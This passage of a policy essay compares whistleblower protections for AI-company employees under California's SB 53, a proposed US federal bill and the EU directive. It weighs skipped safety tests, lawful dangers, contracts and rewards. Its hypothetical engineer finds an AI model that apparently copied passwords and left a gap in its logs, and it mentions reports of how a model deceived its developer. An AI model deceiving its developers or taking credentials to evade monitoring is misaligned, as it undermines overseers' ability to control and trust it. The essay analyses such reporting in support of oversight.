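California's rules have two tiers, the stronger of which protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the Labor Code section reproduced by FindLaw, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules or that a catastrophic risk created by its work puts public health or safety in "specific and substantial danger." She may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, her own superiors, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

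California's general whistleblower law protects all other employees. It covers reports to a government agency or a superior, but only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. According to LawAI, SB 53's main success was to create new legal duties, which gave all employees new violations to report. These include failing to file an incident report and making a false public statement about safety.

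It is unclear who is covered. LawAI notes that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one could include only part of the safety team. A developer that assigns few people to search for deception may therefore have few covered employees. Contractors fall outside both tiers unless a court treats them as employees.

Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give the employee monthly updates. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the report accuses. Once a report about a model has gone to the board, the company will struggle to argue that it had not "discovered" the event.

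LawAI warns that a company could probably work out who sent a report through the anonymous channel, especially if few people are allowed to use it, and the act does not expressly forbid the company from trying. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel but needs reasonable cause to win a retaliation case. An employee who reports a sincere suspicion without reasonable cause may therefore have no claim under this section if the company identifies her and retaliates.

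An employee who sues must show that her report contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief, which stays in force while the company appeals, and must consider whether the retaliation would deter other employees from reporting. An employee who wins can recover her lawyers' fees. According to LawAI, the state's own penalty is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002 percent of revenue for the smallest company that qualifies as a large frontier developer.

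### Skipped tests and lawful dangers in California

SB 53's protection for someone who reports a skipped test depends mostly on what the developer promised. California can penalize a large frontier developer for breaking its own published safety framework, as Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) notes. If the framework promises a monthly search of internal activity logs and the company skips the March search, SB 53 protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe this and tells the state.

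If a developer promises in its framework only to review logs "as appropriate", skipping the review may be lawful. A covered employee could then rely only on the rule about catastrophic danger, which requires a specific danger, and she can't describe one because nobody has looked for it. By promising less, a developer can therefore reduce both what its employees may report and what the state may penalize.

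The ban on false statements closes part of this gap. If a developer tells the public that it searches its logs every month but does not, it has probably made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. An employee could report that statement even if the framework never mentioned the search.

Reports of misbehavior that is alarming but lawful also have trouble qualifying for protection. Suppose the engineer's company decides that the four-minute gap was not a critical safety incident, and she disagrees. If her job is ordinary programming, she may not be a covered employee, so she has to report a violation of the law to be protected. The obvious violation is the company's failure to file an incident report, but California gives it 15 days from discovery to file. If the company discovered the incident on April 6, the report is not late until April 22. Even then, she may not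 know whether the company filed one, because the reports are confidential. LawAI suggests that this gives companies a reason to tell their staff when they have reported.

A covered employee does not need to have found a violation to be protected, but she needs reasonable cause to believe that a danger is large enough to count as a catastrophic risk. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be enough, and thinks the difficulty of estimating such risks will deter people from reporting. New York's general whistleblower law protects employees who warn of significant harm to even one person, so an engineer in Manhattan may be safer reporting the same concern than one in San Francisco.

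A state can fix both problems without changing who counts as a covered employee. It could protect covered employees who reasonably believe that a developer has skipped a required test or failed to investigate a specific warning sign, whether or not the warning turns out to matter. The engineer who is confident that nobody opened a flagged transcript for three weeks would then be protected if she reported that, without having to estimate how many deaths the behavior it records might cause.

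### The federal bill

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would set a national minimum. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It protects current and former employees and contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be one of three things:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
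- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology

Employees could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or someone inside the company with authority to act. An employee who faced retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to court if the Labor Department had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for her costs.

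*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that federal law has used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe. This standard is a large improvement on California's law because the danger does not have to reach 50 casualties.

The words "failure to appropriately respond" are more troublesome. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026) that this wording requires an employee to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and lets an employer point to any response, even a cosmetic one. The engineer, for example, replaced the copied passwords within half an hour and paused the model, so the company could say that it had responded appropriately and that she was therefore unprotected when she told a regulator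 about the gap.

Gitau and colleagues would delete the bill's wording on failure to respond to a danger, but that wording is the most useful part of the bill for employees who report a decision not to investigate. A manager who tells staff to leave a queue of alerts unread has failed to respond to a danger, if the alerts are specific enough. A better amendment would protect reports of the danger and, separately, reports that the company did not investigate it. Neither version clearly covers reports that a company never ran a routine search, since nobody could yet name a specific danger.

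The bill also doesn't cover reports of state law violations. An employee who reported that her company had skipped a test promised under SB 53 would have only California's protection, so Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover state AI laws. They also want it to protect outside evaluators. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the person doing the work, so METR's staff at Anthropic would probably have no claim if Anthropic cut off their access for reporting something.

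**Contracts and equity.** In 2024, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The federal bill would stop a company from using a contract to take away an employee's rights, but would not penalize the company for writing one that tries to. Sayidali and colleagues cite a GAO report from March, which found that sweeping confidentiality agreements deter people even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know that. SEC rules make it a violation just to impose such an agreement, and the agency has collected an $18 million penalty in one case. Similarly, SB 53 already forbids a developer even to adopt a policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report.

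Gitau and colleagues also propose fines of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue for retaliation. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the maximum fine would be $5 million, or 500 times California's maximum.

The bill was still in a Senate committee in July 2026, with no recorded activity, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which gave it a better chance of a vote. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors have to start again. They would then face a Democratic majority, which takes over in January, according to Dille (2026) in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*.

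The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, also includes whistleblower protections. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced a bill that three House members introduced in October to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at any workplace under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction.

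### The European Union

The EU extended its general whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, to violations of the AI Act from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission opened an online channel for reporting such violations. People can anonymously submit reports in any official EU language and exchange messages with the Commission's AI Office.

The directive protects people who report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. It covers contractors, suppliers' staff, volunteers, job applicants and former workers, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. LawAI considers the coverage of relatives relevant to the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. If an employee shows that she reported and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the harm was unconnected to the report.

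EU law protects employees who report skipped tests more strongly than California law does. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to document that testing. This duty applies whatever the developer has promised, so a report that it ran no such tests concerns a breach of the law. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers reports of attempts to conceal a breach and of breaches that are very likely to happen, but it does not generally cover dangers that no rule addresses.

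Unlike SB 53 and the federal bill, the directive also protects public disclosure if the authorities have failed to act within the time allowed, normally three months, or if the public faces imminent danger. But EU countries enforce this protection through their own laws and courts, which may be of little practical use to an engineer fired by an American company in California.

| Question | SB 53 | Federal bill | EU directive |
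|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover contractors? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can an employee report a skipped test? | If the developer had promised it or lied about it | If it was a failure to respond to a specific danger | Yes, if the AI Act requires the test |
| Can an employee report a lawful danger? | Covered employees only, above a very high threshold | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Generally not |
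| Does it protect going public? | No | No | In limited circumstances |

### Objections

**Trade secrets.** An employee who reports how a model deceived its developer may have to disclose how the company trains and monitors the model. California exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law, but officials may share them with other agencies after considering the risk to trade secrets. Federal trade secret law gives immunity to people who confidentially tell the government about a suspected violation of law. That immunity does not clearly cover someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, so a statute that protects such reports should say that it overrides trade secret claims. Public disclosure is a greater threat to trade secrets because competitors can read it. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure only if other channels have failed or would be futile, or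 if the danger is serious and imminent.

**Mistaken reports.** The engineer could be wrong about the gap, since another program might have been using the model's account. Protecting only people who are right would deter most people with useful information, because few can be certain. The reasonable-belief standard excludes careless accusations, and a mistaken confidential report harms the company much less than a newspaper story. The False Claims Act study suggests that even cash rewards need not overwhelm investigators with bad cases, but those suits require a lawyer and a formal complaint, so an online form for AI employees would probably attract more weak reports.

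Managers who fear whistleblowers may hold smaller meetings and limit who can see a model's logs. This would add to an existing problem, since lawyers already discourage frank writing after data breaches for fear of lawsuits. Guarded discussion makes faults harder to find, because engineers find them partly by comparing notes. A law can reduce this harm by protecting internal reports as strongly as external ones, so that an engineer who trusts her managers has no reason to report outside the company. Requiring logs and written records also leaves managers less to gain from secrecy, because a company that restricted access to its logs would still have to explain to an inspector which people were reading them.

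**Rewards and internal channels.** A cash reward might tempt an employee to go to the state before telling her manager, which would delay a fix the company could have made the same day. The SEC, which pays 10 to 30 percent of penalties in successful cases worth more than $1 million, addresses this by letting an employee who reports internally first keep her place in line for a reward if she goes to the SEC within 120 days. The agency has said that roughly four in five of the insiders it rewarded had first raised their concerns within the company. That figure excludes everyone whose tip led to no reward, so it may overstate how often employees try internal channels.

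Rewards of this kind would be weak under current AI laws in any case. Thirty percent of SB 53's maximum penalty is $300,000, about a seventh of the equity that Kokotajlo stood to lose. A reward based on a fine also pays nothing for reporting a lawful danger. A legislature could instead pay a fixed sum for a confirmed report that a developer had skipped a required test. An employee would gain nothing by waiting for the damage to grow, and the state could verify the claim by asking for the test results.
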